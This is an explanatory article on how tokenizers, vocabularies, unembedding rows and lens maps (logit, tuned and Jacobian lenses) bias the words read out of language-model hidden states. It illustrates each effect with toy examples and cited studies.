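# How the vocabulary and tokenizer shape conclusions drawn from reading out model internals

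## What does it mean to read a model's internal state as words?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It computes each prediction through dozens of rounds of arithmetic on long lists of numbers, and nobody can tell what those numbers stand for by looking at them. Mechanistic interpretability tries to find out, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the field as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. One of the field's most popular tools turns these numbers, the model's internal state, into words. A model already has machinery for converting its last internal state into a choice of word, and researchers can apply that machinery to an earlier state to see what comes out.

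Researchers have used the words read from a model's internal state to trace how a prediction takes shape, to look for facts that the model works out on the way to an answer, and to argue that models process other languages through English. But the words can come only from a fixed list that the developers chose before training, and their ranking depends partly on the model's output matrix, which is the same for every state. This raises the question of how much of a conclusion comes from the state and how much from the list and the matrix.

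### Tokens, tokenizers and the vocabulary

Before a model processes text, a fixed procedure called the tokenizer splits it into tokens. A token may be a word, part of a word, a character or a single byte. The vocabulary is the full list of tokens that the model can output. OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, has 50,257 tokens, and the later GPT-4o has about 200,000. Even the larger vocabulary is far too small to give every word its own token. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) notes, for example, that "Colosseum" takes four tokens in Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

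Many current tokenizers get their vocabulary from byte-pair encoding. The algorithm starts with single bytes, finds the pair of neighbouring units that occurs most often in a sample of text, adds the merged pair to the vocabulary as a new unit, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches its planned size. Strings that are common in the sample become single tokens. If the sample is mostly English, those strings are mostly English.

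The rule that splits text before merging matters as well as the sample. GPT-2's tokenizer first divides text into chunks, treating a word as a run of letters, and no merge can cross from one chunk into the next. This rule keeps the English word "Nepali" whole because it is six letters in a row. The Nepali word for the language, नेपाली (*nepālī*), also has six characters, but three are vowel signs, which the Unicode standard classes as marks, not letters. The rule therefore cuts the word into six chunks, as *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) shows character by character. A rule that also allows marks keeps the word in one chunk.

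On the same set of translated sentences, Regmi and colleagues counted 10.97 tokens per Nepali word and 1.28 per English word with GPT-2's tokenizer, which uses the letters-only rule. With GPT-4o's, which also admits marks, they counted 2.32 and 1.23. Adding Nepali text barely narrows the gap under the letters-only rule. When they raised the Nepali share of the sample from 5% to 95%, tokens per word changed by 1.7% under that rule, compared with 33.9% when marks were admitted. The letters-only rule is still common. Among the most-downloaded text-generation models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, they found it in 63.3% of those they could classify.

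Computers store text as bytes, and a character outside the basic Latin set takes two to four of them. Byte-level vocabularies include a token for each of the 256 possible bytes, so the tokenizer can encode any text, even characters that have no token of their own. *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the tokenizer of Alibaba's Qwen3.8 uses these single-byte tokens for characters beyond basic Latin. They made up 0.003% of tokens in Russian text, 0.44% in Chinese and 45% in Amharic. The figure depends on the vocabulary as much as on the language. In Thai, it was 0.06% for Qwen3.8 and 13.4% for MiniMax-M3.1-Flash, another Chinese model.

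In the extreme case, a vocabulary lacks a script entirely. TinyLlama, a small open model, has no Odia characters in its vocabulary. Pramod (2026), in *Efficiency Measured in English*, found that 93.6% of the tokens it uses for Odia text are raw bytes, and the rest are spaces, digits and punctuation. A list of TinyLlama's top-ranked tokens therefore cannot contain an Odia word, whatever information about Odia its internal states may hold.

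Many vocabulary entries are fragments that fall between whole words and raw bytes. *Writing-System-Level Tokenizer Adaptation for Byte-Level BPE* (Didenko, 2026) describes several, including a token in the vocabulary of GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open model, that consists of the Cyrillic letter о and the first half of the next Cyrillic letter's encoding. This token is useful for building longer tokens but meaningless to a reader who finds it at the top of a readout.

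Even well-served languages differ in how many of their words are single tokens. In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think in English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) checked 75-word lists in several languages against the tokenizer of Llama-3.1-70B. They found that 55 of the English words were single tokens, compared with 35 of the Mandarin words and 17 of the German words. A method that prints one token at a time can therefore name many more of these concepts with a whole word in English than in German.

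### Hidden states and the unembedding matrix

After the tokenizer splits the text into tokens, the model replaces each token with a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. It then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the vector at every position, using only the vectors at that position and earlier ones. The vector at one layer and one token position is called a hidden state. In Qwen3.5-9B, a mid-sized open model, each hidden state has 4,096 numbers.

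At the first layer, the state holds little more than the identity of the current token. By the last layer, the model can compute its prediction for the next token from the state. To do this, it normalizes the state to a standard scale and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, usually written W_U. This matrix has one row for each token, with as many entries as the hidden state. The model scores a token by multiplying each entry of the normalized state by the matching entry in the token's row and adding up the products. This score is the token's logit, and the row is its readout row. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

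The rows are fixed once training ends, so a readout uses the same rows for every prompt and layer. Each probability depends on the whole vocabulary because the sum runs over every token in it.

### The logit lens

In 2020 a pseudonymous writer known as nostalgebraist tried the obvious experiment on GPT-2: skip the remaining layers and apply the final step to a hidden state from the middle of the model. The method is called the logit lens. For a hidden state h from any layer, it computes

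softmax(W_U norm(h)),

where norm is the model's own final normalization. The result is a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and sorting the probabilities gives a ranked list. Researchers usually look at the top few entries for each layer and position, laid out as a grid.

The unembedding matrix can give a meaningful reading of an earlier layer only if that layer uses roughly the same coordinates as the last one, which is not guaranteed. The coordinates tend to carry over, though imperfectly, because each layer adds its result to the running vector instead of replacing it. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, identifies the approach's main limitation as its assumption that intermediate states live in the same vector space as the output vocabulary. In practice, early layers often give odd or superficial continuations, and later layers converge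 on the final answer. In Lincroft and colleagues' Eiffel Tower example, the layer-20 state at the word "Tower" ranks "France" first and "Paris" third.

The logit lens is the simplest member of a family. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Readout Prism*, write its members in a common form. A map T carries the hidden state to the space in which the output matrix works, and each readout row then scores the result:

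score of token v = w_v · T(h),

where w_v is the row for token v and the dot stands for multiplying number by number and adding up. In the logit lens, T is the final normalization and nothing more. The tuned lens, which Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, adds a learned map for each layer, trained to match the model's final prediction. For the Jacobian lens, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, use as the map the average effect of small changes in the hidden state on later final-layer states. The maps of both lenses come from a body of text, the fitting corpus, so the choice of text is one more influence on the list.

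Two other kinds of readout don't rank tokens directly. Patchscopes insert a hidden state into another prompt and let a model put it into words. Sparse features are directions that a second, smaller network learns from the hidden states. Only a few are active at once, and people or models name them afterwards. *Capsule Lens* (2026) observes that all these methods, including those that rank tokens, translate states into tokens, language or features because those are easier to interpret than the states themselves.

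### A toy example

Suppose a model's hidden states have only two numbers, and its vocabulary has only two tokens, "big" and 大, the Chinese character for the same idea. Leave the normalization out. The state is h = (2, 1), the readout row for "big" is (1.2, 0.2), and the row for 大 is (1.0, 0.5). The scores are

big: 2 × 1.2 + 1 × 0.2 = 2.6

大: 2 × 1.0 + 1 × 0.5 = 2.5

So "big" leads, with a probability of about 52%. A researcher who prints only the top token sees an English word. Now delete "big" from the vocabulary. 大 leads, with a probability of 100%, and the researcher sees Chinese. The state is (2, 1) in both cases. (A real model trained without the token would have somewhat different states as well. The example isolates what the list does on its own.)

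The map can have the same effect. If the lens multiplies the second number by 1.4 before scoring, the state becomes (2, 1.4), the scores become 2.68 and 2.70, and 大 ranks first even though the vocabulary hasn't changed.

The state (2, 1) is exactly twice the row for 大, so building it from the two rows takes two parts of 大 and none of "big". Yet "big" scores higher, because its row is longer. A score measures how far the state extends along a row, multiplied by the length of that row, rather than how much of the row went into the state.

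A readout basis is a set of named directions used to describe a hidden state. For the logit lens, the directions are the readout rows and the names are the tokens. The term "basis" is slightly loose, because in linear algebra a basis has exactly as many directions as the space has dimensions, so each vector can be written as a combination of them in only one way. The toy vocabulary meets that condition, with two rows in two dimensions. The unembedding matrix of Qwen3.5-9B has 248,320 rows in 4,096 dimensions, about sixty for each dimension. With more directions than dimensions, a state can be written as many different combinations, as Gurnee and colleagues point out for the token directions of the Jacobian lens. A list of top tokens is therefore one of many possible descriptions of a state.

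### Three claims that are easy to run together

Before building a tool for teaching the logit lens, Lincroft and colleagues tried the method with thirteen philosophy graduate students, using Llama-3.1-8B. One student, curious about gender stereotypes, entered a prompt that paired man with woman, king with queen and actor with actress, and ended after "pilot". Several intermediate layers ranked "steward" highly, but the final layer's top prediction was "co", presumably the start of "copilot".

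The statement that a model considered a stereotype and then thought better of it combines claims about how tokens ranked, what the internal state represented, and whether the model used it. The grid of tokens supports these three claims to very different degrees.

The claim about ranking is that "steward" scores near the top at those layers. Anyone with the model's weights can repeat the calculation and get the same answer if they use the same tokenizer, matrix and map.

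The claim about content is that the hidden state represents the concept, here something like cabin crew. A token's high rank is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because tokens don't correspond neatly to concepts. He and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-2B the prompt "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a", and the logit lens scored "bug" about 20 logits above "insect". But every sense of "bug" shares one row of the unembedding matrix, so the score alone doesn't show whether the hidden state represents a software fault or an insect. Supporting a claim about content requires comparing readouts across many prompts. The readout should change when the concept changes and hold steady when only the wording does. The student had only one prompt and was "not sure" how to draw firm conclusions from it.

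Even a thorough comparison of that kind shows only that someone can recover the information from the state. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a model's refusals of harmful requests. If certain internal values at a layer correlate with refusal, a researcher can say that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not yet that the layer computes it, because an earlier process could be causing both the values and the refusal.

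The claim about use is that later layers take "steward" from the state and compute with it. Reading the state cannot establish this. That takes an intervention, usually activation patching, which copies a hidden state from one run of a model into another to see what changes in the output. In Lincroft and colleagues' Eiffel Tower example, the model completes the target prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". When they copied the layer-20 state at "Tower" into that run at the same layer, the answer became "Paris".

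So the state contained enough to change the answer in that context. This doesn't show that the token "France", which ranked first for that state, played any part, because the patch moved the entire vector, including everything in it that the vocabulary has no token for. To credit one word with the effect, a researcher has to change the state only along that word's direction. Even if that changed the answer, it would not show which language the model computes in, because "big" and 大 may be two labels for largely the same direction, as they nearly are in the toy example. He and colleagues also say that the language of the top tokens does not by itself establish the language the model is working in.

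A token's rank does not reliably indicate whether the model uses it. Lincroft and colleagues warn that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and that information the model relies on may never appear among the top-ranked tokens.

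## Why do some tokens rank high whatever the model is computing?

In the toy example, "big" outranks 大 only because its row is longer. The cosine of the angle between state and row, which is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, is 1.00 for 大 and 0.96 for "big". But the row for "big" has length 1.22, compared with 1.12 for 大, and the extra length outweighs the lower cosine.

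Row length depends only on the token, so "big" has this advantage in every prompt and at every layer. Length becomes a handicap when a state points away from a row, because the score is then negative and a longer row makes it more negative. One suggested reason readouts of multilingual models show so much English is that English tokens have longer rows.

### Which tokens have long rows?

Row length has no simple relationship with token frequency. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish et al., 2026) plots one against the other for OLMo-1B, a small open model, early in its training. Rows got longer with frequency up to about 10,000 occurrences in a sample of English text, then shorter for the most common tokens. In GPT-2 small, by contrast, the longest rows tend to belong to rare tokens, according to *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight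 Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026).

A row's length is also partly arbitrary. The final normalization multiplies each number in the state by a learned constant, its gain. He, Shen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Read Out* that halving the gain for one number and doubling the matching entry in every row leaves all the scores the same. Doing this to the second number in the toy example turns the state into (2, 0.5) and the rows into (1.2, 0.4) for "big" and (1.0, 1.0) for 大. The scores are still 2.6 and 2.5, but now 大 has the longer row, 1.41 against 1.26, and "big" has the better cosine, 1.00 against 0.86.

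The two versions of the model give identical outputs for every prompt, but the explanation that "big" wins because of its long row is true of only one of them. Comparing row lengths therefore requires choosing a convention first, such as folding the gain into the rows.

### The shared direction and word frequency

The rows of a trained model's output matrix tend to point in similar directions. In GPT-2 small, the average cosine between a row and the mean of all rows is 0.518, whereas it would be almost zero if the rows pointed in unrelated directions. This happens because each training step pulls the row of the correct next token towards the hidden state and pushes all the other rows away from it, so tens of thousands of rows keep moving in the same direction.

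A component that all rows share equally cannot affect the ranking. Adding (1, −1) to both toy rows raises both scores by 1, so the gap between them stays at 0.1. The component affects the ranking only when some tokens have more of it than others, and word frequency is one source of such differences.

In GPT-2 the mechanism is easy to see. After applying the gain, the final normalization adds a fixed vector, the bias b, so each score has two parts:

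score of token v = w_v · (scaled state) + w_v · b.

The second part is a fixed bonus or penalty for each token, regardless of the prompt. *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2023) found that in GPT-2 small this amount tracks how often the token occurs in the training text, with a rank correlation of 0.78. Removing b made rare words more probable and common words less so. The logit lens applies the model's own final normalization, so it adds the same bonuses and penalties at every layer.

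*Backward Lens* (2024) reports that vectors with almost no length decode to much the same tokens as the zero vector. When the state is zero, a GPT-2 readout ranks tokens only by the fixed bonus each one gets regardless of the state.

The bias b matters less in larger models. Kobayashi and colleagues measured how far each model's average predictions were from plain word frequencies. Removing b raised this distance from 0.14 to 0.83 in GPT-2 small, but only to 0.17 in the two largest versions of GPT-2. Many newer models have no b.

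Still, a logit lens's overall bias toward some tokens can be large. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* compares the average of the lens's predictions over a large sample of text with the average of the model's final predictions. The two averages would match if the lens favoured no token. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, they differed by about 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, the final predictions of a small Pythia model and one 75 times its size differed by 0.0068 bits.

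Which tokens rank high depends on the lens. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, applied the tuned lens to Pythia-6.9B. At the first layer, one of the ten most common tokens, such as "the", ranked first more than 75% of the time, compared with 33% at the final layer. With the logit lens, most of the top tokens in early layers were not among the thousand most common.

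Gupta and colleagues attribute the logit lens's result to its poor fit to early layers. They take the tuned lens's result as evidence that the model starts with statistical guesses and refines them in later layers. To check that the tuned lens wasn't itself producing this result, they retrained it with the token "the" counting a thousandth as much. "The" was still the second most frequent top token in early layers.

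That makes one artefact unlikely, but another is still possible. A lens trained to match the model's final predictions will predict something close to overall word frequencies when the state carries little information about the next token. The early guess may therefore come from the lens rather than the model.

### Tokens the model hardly saw in training

Developers often build the tokenizer from one sample of text and train the model on another, so some strings are common enough in the first sample to get a token but almost absent from the second. The best-known example is SolidGoldMagikarp, a Reddit username with its own entry in GPT-2's vocabulary. Researchers call these glitch tokens because a prompt containing one can produce garbled output.

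In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) searched for under-trained tokens by prompting models to repeat suspicious tokens and counting those whose probability never reached 1%. The count was typically between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary, with 67 in GPT-2 XL and 556 in Llama 3 8B. It depends heavily on how well the tokenizer's training text matches the model's. Pythia 6.7B and OLMo 7B have essentially the same tokenizer, built from Pythia's training data, but Land and Bartolo confirmed 14 under-trained tokens in Pythia and 178 in OLMo.

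The model hardly ever saw these tokens, yet their rows share a direction instead of being close to random. Every training step pushes away the rows of all tokens that were not the answer, and these tokens are almost never the answer. The shared direction allows the model to give them strongly negative scores. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024) also found that these tokens cluster together.

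This arrangement keeps glitch tokens off the list at the final layer, where training acts on the scores. A state from an earlier layer may lack the component that makes their scores negative. If that component points the other way, all the glitch tokens can rise in the ranking together.

The closest evidence that these tokens do surface comes from attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between positions. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* ranked tokens by how much of each token's row lay within the set of directions used by a given head in GPT-2 small. With the raw rows, this score had an average correlation of 0.73 with row length, so long rows, many of which belong to glitch tokens, tended to score high whatever the head did. Subtracting the mean row and then scaling all rows to the same length brought the correlation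 down to −0.15. The result applies only partly to lenses because this score, unlike a lens, counts a strongly negative match as highly as a positive one.

Tokens can also rank high because they appeared too often in training. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) examined the output matrix of Qwen2.5-1.5B and found clusters of over-represented tokens along its dominant directions. Any state with a component along one of these directions would raise the scores of the whole cluster.

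### One matrix for input and output

A model also needs a matrix that turns each incoming token into its first vector. Some models, including GPT-2 and the smaller Qwen3 models, reuse the output matrix for this, which is called weight tying and saves parameters. Weight tying might also seem to help early-layer readouts, since the states then start out in the coordinates of the output matrix.

Lopardo and colleagues found the opposite when they compared a tied version of OLMo-1B with an untied one. After they fitted a linear map between each pair of matrices, the tied matrix resembled the untied output matrix (average cosine 0.719) more than the untied input matrix (0.525). The likely reason is that about 70% of the learning signal in early training came from the output side. Multiplying the input side's signal by five only slightly increased the tied matrix's similarity to the untied input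 matrix, which was 0.222 instead of 0.216 after 10,000 steps.

So the shared matrix works mostly as an output matrix, and the early layers have to start from vectors better suited to scoring tokens than to further computation. Using a tuned lens, Lopardo and colleagues found that predictions read from the input layer were about 9.2 bits from the final predictions in the tied model and 7.0 bits in the untied one. Tying may not account for the whole gap, because the two models were trained on different editions of the same dataset and each is a single run.

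Tying has a more obvious effect with the plain logit lens. A token's first vector comes from its own row, so its score there is close to the dot product of that row with itself, which other tokens' scores rarely exceed. The early layers of the grid should therefore repeat the prompt. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* reports that in the open models BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top token is often the input token in more than half the layers.

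### The same state under another checkpoint's matrix

The output matrix changes during training, which affects comparisons between readouts from different stages. He and colleagues gave the prompt "The keys to the cabinet" to a checkpoint of Pythia-1B from step 1,000 of 143,000. The last hidden state gives "is" a higher score than "are" when read out with the checkpoint's own matrix, but a lower score when read out with the matrix from the end of training.

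They split the change in a token's score between two checkpoints into three terms. Write h for the earlier state, w for the token's earlier row, and Δ for the change in each:

change in score = Δh · w + h · Δw + Δh · Δw.

The first term comes from the change in the state, the second from the change in the row, and the third from both changing together. Suppose that in the toy example the state moves from (2, 1) to (2, 2) while the row for 大 moves from (1.0, 0.5) to (1.0, 0.8). The score for 大 rises from 2.5 to 3.6, and the scores alone show only this total rise of 1.1. The state accounts for 0.5 of it, the row for 0.3 and the joint term for 0.3.

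Researchers often date a capability by the first checkpoint at which the right answer outscores the wrong one, but the hidden state may contain the relevant information earlier. He and colleagues bypassed the output matrix by training a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts directly from the hidden state whether the subject is singular or plural. In Pythia-6.9B at step 512, the probe was right 93% of the time, while the model's own scores favoured the right verb 50% of the time, which is chance. By step 2,000 both were at 100%. A study of outputs alone would therefore date the learning of subject number too late.

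The output matrix doesn't fully explain this delay. He and colleagues also scored the step-512 states with the matrices of other intermediate checkpoints, and none did better than chance, which suggests that the states had to change too. Across a set of prompts like the "is" and "are" example, the final matrix raised the accuracy of Pythia-1B's step-1,000 states from 80.0% to 92.5%, but accuracy fell to 56.6% when He and colleagues rotated the final matrix to match the early one as closely as possible. The example shows that the choice of matrix can reverse an answer, but it is weak evidence that the final matrix gives a truer reading of early states.

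For more direct evidence, He and colleagues trained small models of 31 million parameters that differed only in how fast the output matrix learned. With a faster matrix, the model's outputs caught up with the probe sooner, but the final losses agreed to within 0.06 nats. Two training recipes can therefore make the same capability seem to emerge at different times, yet produce almost equally good models. They ran each setting only once. The problem also occurs mostly early in training. In the Pythia models, the matrix goes through its main reorganization between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through.

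### Punctuation from image patches

A vision-language model cuts an image into patches, turns each patch into a vector, and passes these vectors to a language model along with the text. The vocabulary has no entries for patches, but the logit lens still produces a ranked list of tokens for each one. In *When Language Overwrites Vision*, Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026) applied the lens to patches at layers 26 to 28 and got mostly commas, articles and prepositions.

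They suspected a component that text vectors have in common. To find it, they collected vectors for the tokens of many image captions and computed their mean m and the directions k₁, k₂ and so on along which they vary most. They then removed the first few of these directions from each patch vector v:

v − Σ ((v − m) · kᵢ) kᵢ.

After the removal, one patch's decoded token changed from "a" to "doorway" and another's from "by" to "refrigerator". Other patches decoded as "bench" and "deck".

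Removing the directions along which text varies most is likely to push the most common text tokens down, so other tokens have to take their place. The new words are informative because they name things in the pictures, but the demonstration covers only eleven patches from four images and gives no success rate over a larger set. Better support comes from a classifier that Saini and colleagues trained to detect 80 kinds of object from the patch vectors. It did better after the removal throughout the model.

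The removed component may not be mere clutter. Removing it reduced the share of captions that mention an absent object from 35.2% to 29.8% in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 52.8% to 45.6% in LLaVA-1.5-7B. But LLaVA's captions also mentioned fewer of the objects that were present, 75.1% instead of 77.9%.

### What the corrections discard

Cosine scoring divides each score by the lengths of the row and the state, so only the angle between them matters. In the original toy example, it puts 大 first. This wrongly predicts the model's output, because the model uses row length and gives "big" a higher score. The ranking also depends on the convention for the gain, since cosine scoring puts "big" first in the rescaled version of the same model.

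Centering subtracts the mean row from every row. This alone doesn't change the logit ranking, for the same reason that adding (1, −1) to both rows didn't, but it does change cosines. In GPT-2 small, scaling the rows to equal length almost erased the relation between a row and its frequency bonus, but centering them first preserved it. Centered cosines leave out the shared direction, but they now depend on which tokens are in the vocabulary, because the mean is taken over all of them and is mostly an average of English rows if the vocabulary is mostly English.

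A frequency adjustment removes the advantage of common tokens, for example by deleting b. This also discards useful information, since common words are often the right prediction. When Kobayashi and colleagues deleted b from GPT-2 small, its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 19.4 to 65.9. In the largest GPT-2 it rose only from 11.4 to 12.1, so the effect depends heavily on the model.

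A gentler alternative is to subtract each token's average score over many other prompts at the same layer. Suppose the average state in the toy example is (2, 0.5), which gives "big" an average score of 2.5 and 大 an average of 2.25. In the state (2, 1), "big" scores 0.1 above its average and 大 scores 0.25 above, so 大 ranks first. The subtraction cancels any fixed bonus a token gets. It also cancels everything the prompts have in common, which may include what a researcher is looking for, such as the language the model works in. Row length doesn't cancel, because it still multiplies the remaining difference.

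## What do the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens correct, and what do they add?

Subtracting an average removes a token's fixed advantage, but it doesn't help if the state is in the wrong coordinates. The logit lens scores an early-layer state with unembedding rows that training fitted to last-layer states. The tuned lens and the Jacobian lens each use a matrix to translate the state into the last layer's coordinates before scoring it. They estimate that matrix differently, so the same state can give "red" with one lens and "Mars" with the other.

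### What the logit lens leaves out

Because each layer adds to the running vector,

final state = h + sum of later updates.

The logit lens treats the sum of the later layers' updates as zero. Belrose and colleagues point out that these layers may add much the same vector to every state, and that the unembedding matrix may depend on that vector. Suppose that in the toy example the later layers always add (0, 1). The state (2, 1) becomes (2, 2), and the model outputs 大, which scores 3.0 against 2.8 for "big". The logit lens uses the state before the addition, so it ranks "big" first.

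Adding back a constant fixes that case, but it doesn't help when layers use the numbers in a state differently. Belrose and colleagues compared how these numbers vary together at each layer of Pythia-12B and found that the patterns were less similar the farther apart the layers were. Starting at layer 4, two of the numbers also varied so much that they dominated the comparison.

This problem is worse in some models than in others. The logit lens works reasonably well on GPT-2, but when Belrose and colleagues applied it to a passage run through GPT-Neo-2.7B, it produced nothing interpretable before layer 21.

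### The tuned lens

The tuned lens corrects both problems with a matrix A and a constant vector b for each layer:

softmax(W_U norm(A h + b)).

A starts as the identity matrix, which leaves a state unchanged. Training then adjusts A and b, with the model itself frozen, to minimize the average of

KL(model's final prediction ‖ lens's prediction).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero only if they match. Belrose and colleagues trained for up to 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each.

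The lens is trained to match the model's own prediction rather than the next word in the text, so learning facts about the text that the model doesn't use won't improve the match. But learning shortcuts can improve it a lot. If states of a certain kind usually lead to a certain output, A can learn the connection, even if the model needs another twenty layers to compute that output.

The tuned lens predicts the model's output much better than the logit lens does. It had lower perplexity on every model tested and removed most of the logit lens's bias towards some tokens in GPT-Neo. That bias matters to Belrose and colleagues because researchers often interpret the layer-by-layer predictions as the model updating its beliefs. A rational forecaster's revisions shouldn't be predictable in advance, but anyone who knew the logit lens's bias could predict how its early predictions would change. Belrose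 and colleagues also found that the directions with the most influence on the tuned lens tended to have a large influence on the model's output, so the lens relies at least partly on features of the state that the model also uses.

### The Jacobian lens, step by step

The Jacobian lens starts from a push rather than a prediction. Take the hidden state h at layer ℓ and position t, and add a tiny vector δ to it. The later layers carry the change forward, so the final-layer state shifts at position t and possibly at every later position t′. For a small enough δ, the shift is proportional to the push:

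change in final state at t′ ≈ J(t, t′) δ, where J(t, t′) = ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t.

J(t, t′) is a Jacobian matrix, a square table of derivatives. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the ith number in the final state changes as the jth number in h changes.

A Jacobian from a single prompt mixes the model's general tendency to put a concept into words with whatever that prompt happens to use the concept for. To isolate the general tendency, Gurnee and colleagues average over all source positions t, all target positions t′ from t onwards, and 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens from text resembling the model's pretraining data:

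J_ℓ = average of J(t, t′) over t, t′ ≥ t and prompts.

The lens then applies this matrix to a state, followed by the usual final step:

softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h)).

The Jacobian lens is the same as the logit lens when J_ℓ is the identity matrix. Multiplying W_U by J_ℓ gives each token a lens vector at layer ℓ, and the token's score is roughly the dot product of that vector with h. The lens needs no training, but computing J_ℓ takes one backward pass for each dimension of the hidden state, for every prompt.

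The last step goes beyond what the derivative guarantees, because a derivative describes the effect of tiny changes to the states a model actually had, whereas the lens multiplies the entire state by the matrix. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) adds that an average of many Jacobians need not behave like any one of them, and shows that the average differs from the individual matrices in four open models.

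Hidden states probably lie close to a curved surface within the space of all possible vectors, so only a push along that surface leads to another state the model might normally produce. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) tested whether pushes along the surface account for most of what the lens picks up, and found that much of the lens's explanatory power came from directions leading off the surface. Asking what would happen if the state contained slightly more of something therefore often means asking about states that don't normally occur.

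### Why the two lenses can disagree

The tuned lens estimates what output usually follows internal states similar to the one being read. The Jacobian lens estimates which outputs a small push in the state's direction would make more likely, either immediately or later in the text.

A toy model answers a question about the colour of a planet. One number in its hidden state, x, is 2 if the planet is Mars and 0 otherwise. The later layers carry x forward unchanged as the score for "Mars". They also set the score for "red" to 3 if x is above 1, and to 0 otherwise. When x is 2, "red" scores 3 and "Mars" scores 2, so the model answers "red".

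A tuned lens fitted to these cases learns a slope of 1.5 for "red", because "red" goes up by 3 when x goes up by 2. At x = 2 it gives "red" 3 and "Mars" 2, just as the model does. The Jacobian lens uses average derivatives instead. Raising x from 2 to 2.01 raises the score for "Mars" by 0.01 but leaves "red" at 3, because x was already above the threshold. A small change at x = 0 doesn't move "red" either. The average derivative is 1 for "Mars" and 0 for "red", so at x = 2 the Jacobian lens gives "Mars" 2 and "red" 0.

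In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), written at Anthropic's request, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda explains the difference in much the same way. The tuned lens is fitted by regression, so it picks up whatever the later layers usually compute. The Jacobian lens uses the effect of an infinitesimal change to the state, which is too small to set off that further computation, so its result stays closer to what the state contains now.

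The separation is this clean only because of the sharp threshold. If "red" rose smoothly with x, the derivative would pick up the answer too. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, work out when the two questions have the same answer. If hidden states followed a Gaussian distribution, the many-dimensional bell curve, the average Jacobian would be exactly the slope of the best-fitting straight-line regression,

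average J = Cov(y, h) Cov(h)⁻¹,

where y is the average of the final-layer states from that position onwards and Cov stands for covariance. In the planet example, a bell curve would put some values of x right at the threshold, where the derivative is enormous, and these few cases would pull the average up to the regression slope.

Ostrow and colleagues object that hidden states are known to be non-Gaussian, with a few values orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Yan and colleagues allow for a gap, which they measured in Qwen3-8B and found to be smaller in layers closer to the output. "Correlational" and "causal" fairly describe how researchers fit the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens, respectively, but how much their readouts differ depends on the later layers and the distribution of hidden states. Their targets also differ, since the tuned lens matches the prediction at one position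 and the Jacobian lens covers all later positions.

### What survives the averaging

Averaging lets opposite effects cancel. If pushing along one direction raises a number in the final state by 3 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 3 in the other half, the average effect is zero. A direction that raises the number by 1 in every context has an average effect of 1, so the lens ranks this weaker but more consistent direction higher.

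Ostrow and colleagues turn this into an exact formula. For a push of length one in the direction v,

length of J_ℓ v = size of effect × consistency across positions × consistency across contexts,

where both consistencies lie between 0 and 1. The topic of a document should score well on consistency across positions because it stays the same from word to word, whereas word type changes constantly. Consistency across contexts is low for a direction whose effect depends on an instruction such as "today is opposite day". A concept like that may be present in the state and important to the answer, yet rank low. How much of the state's variation a direction accounts for does not enter the formula, which fits the small share of the state that the lens covers.

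The average also weights positions unevenly: in the Jacobians that Yan and colleagues measured, a small fraction of position pairs carried most of the total effect. Some of these pairs linked a position to itself or its near neighbours, which mostly helps predict the next token. Others involved a few positions that influenced many later ones or were influenced by many earlier ones. Using only the strongest 10% to 20% of positions made the lens noticeably better at recovering intermediate concepts. Trying to separate the two patterns was less successful, because strengthening or weakening one tended to do the same to the other.

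### The comparison on Claude

Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic compared all three lenses on the company's Claude models. They assembled six sets of prompts for which they knew an intermediate concept in advance. The concept was always a single-token word that did not appear in the prompt and was not the predicted output. The sets covered two-step factual questions, questions in other languages, arithmetic with several operations, rhyming couplets, passages that hint at an unnamed concept, and misspelled words.

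For each prompt, they chose one position and counted the concept as recovered at k if it was among the lens's top k tokens at any layer. They plotted the share of concepts recovered against the logarithm of k and scaled the area under the curve so that a lens that always ranked the concept first would score 1.

The Jacobian lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was small for two-step questions and unnamed concepts, and large for the other four. The tuned lens came last overall and recovered almost nothing for unnamed concepts and couplets. In those two sets, the readout position comes just before a full stop or a line break, so a lens that predicts the next token shows little else.

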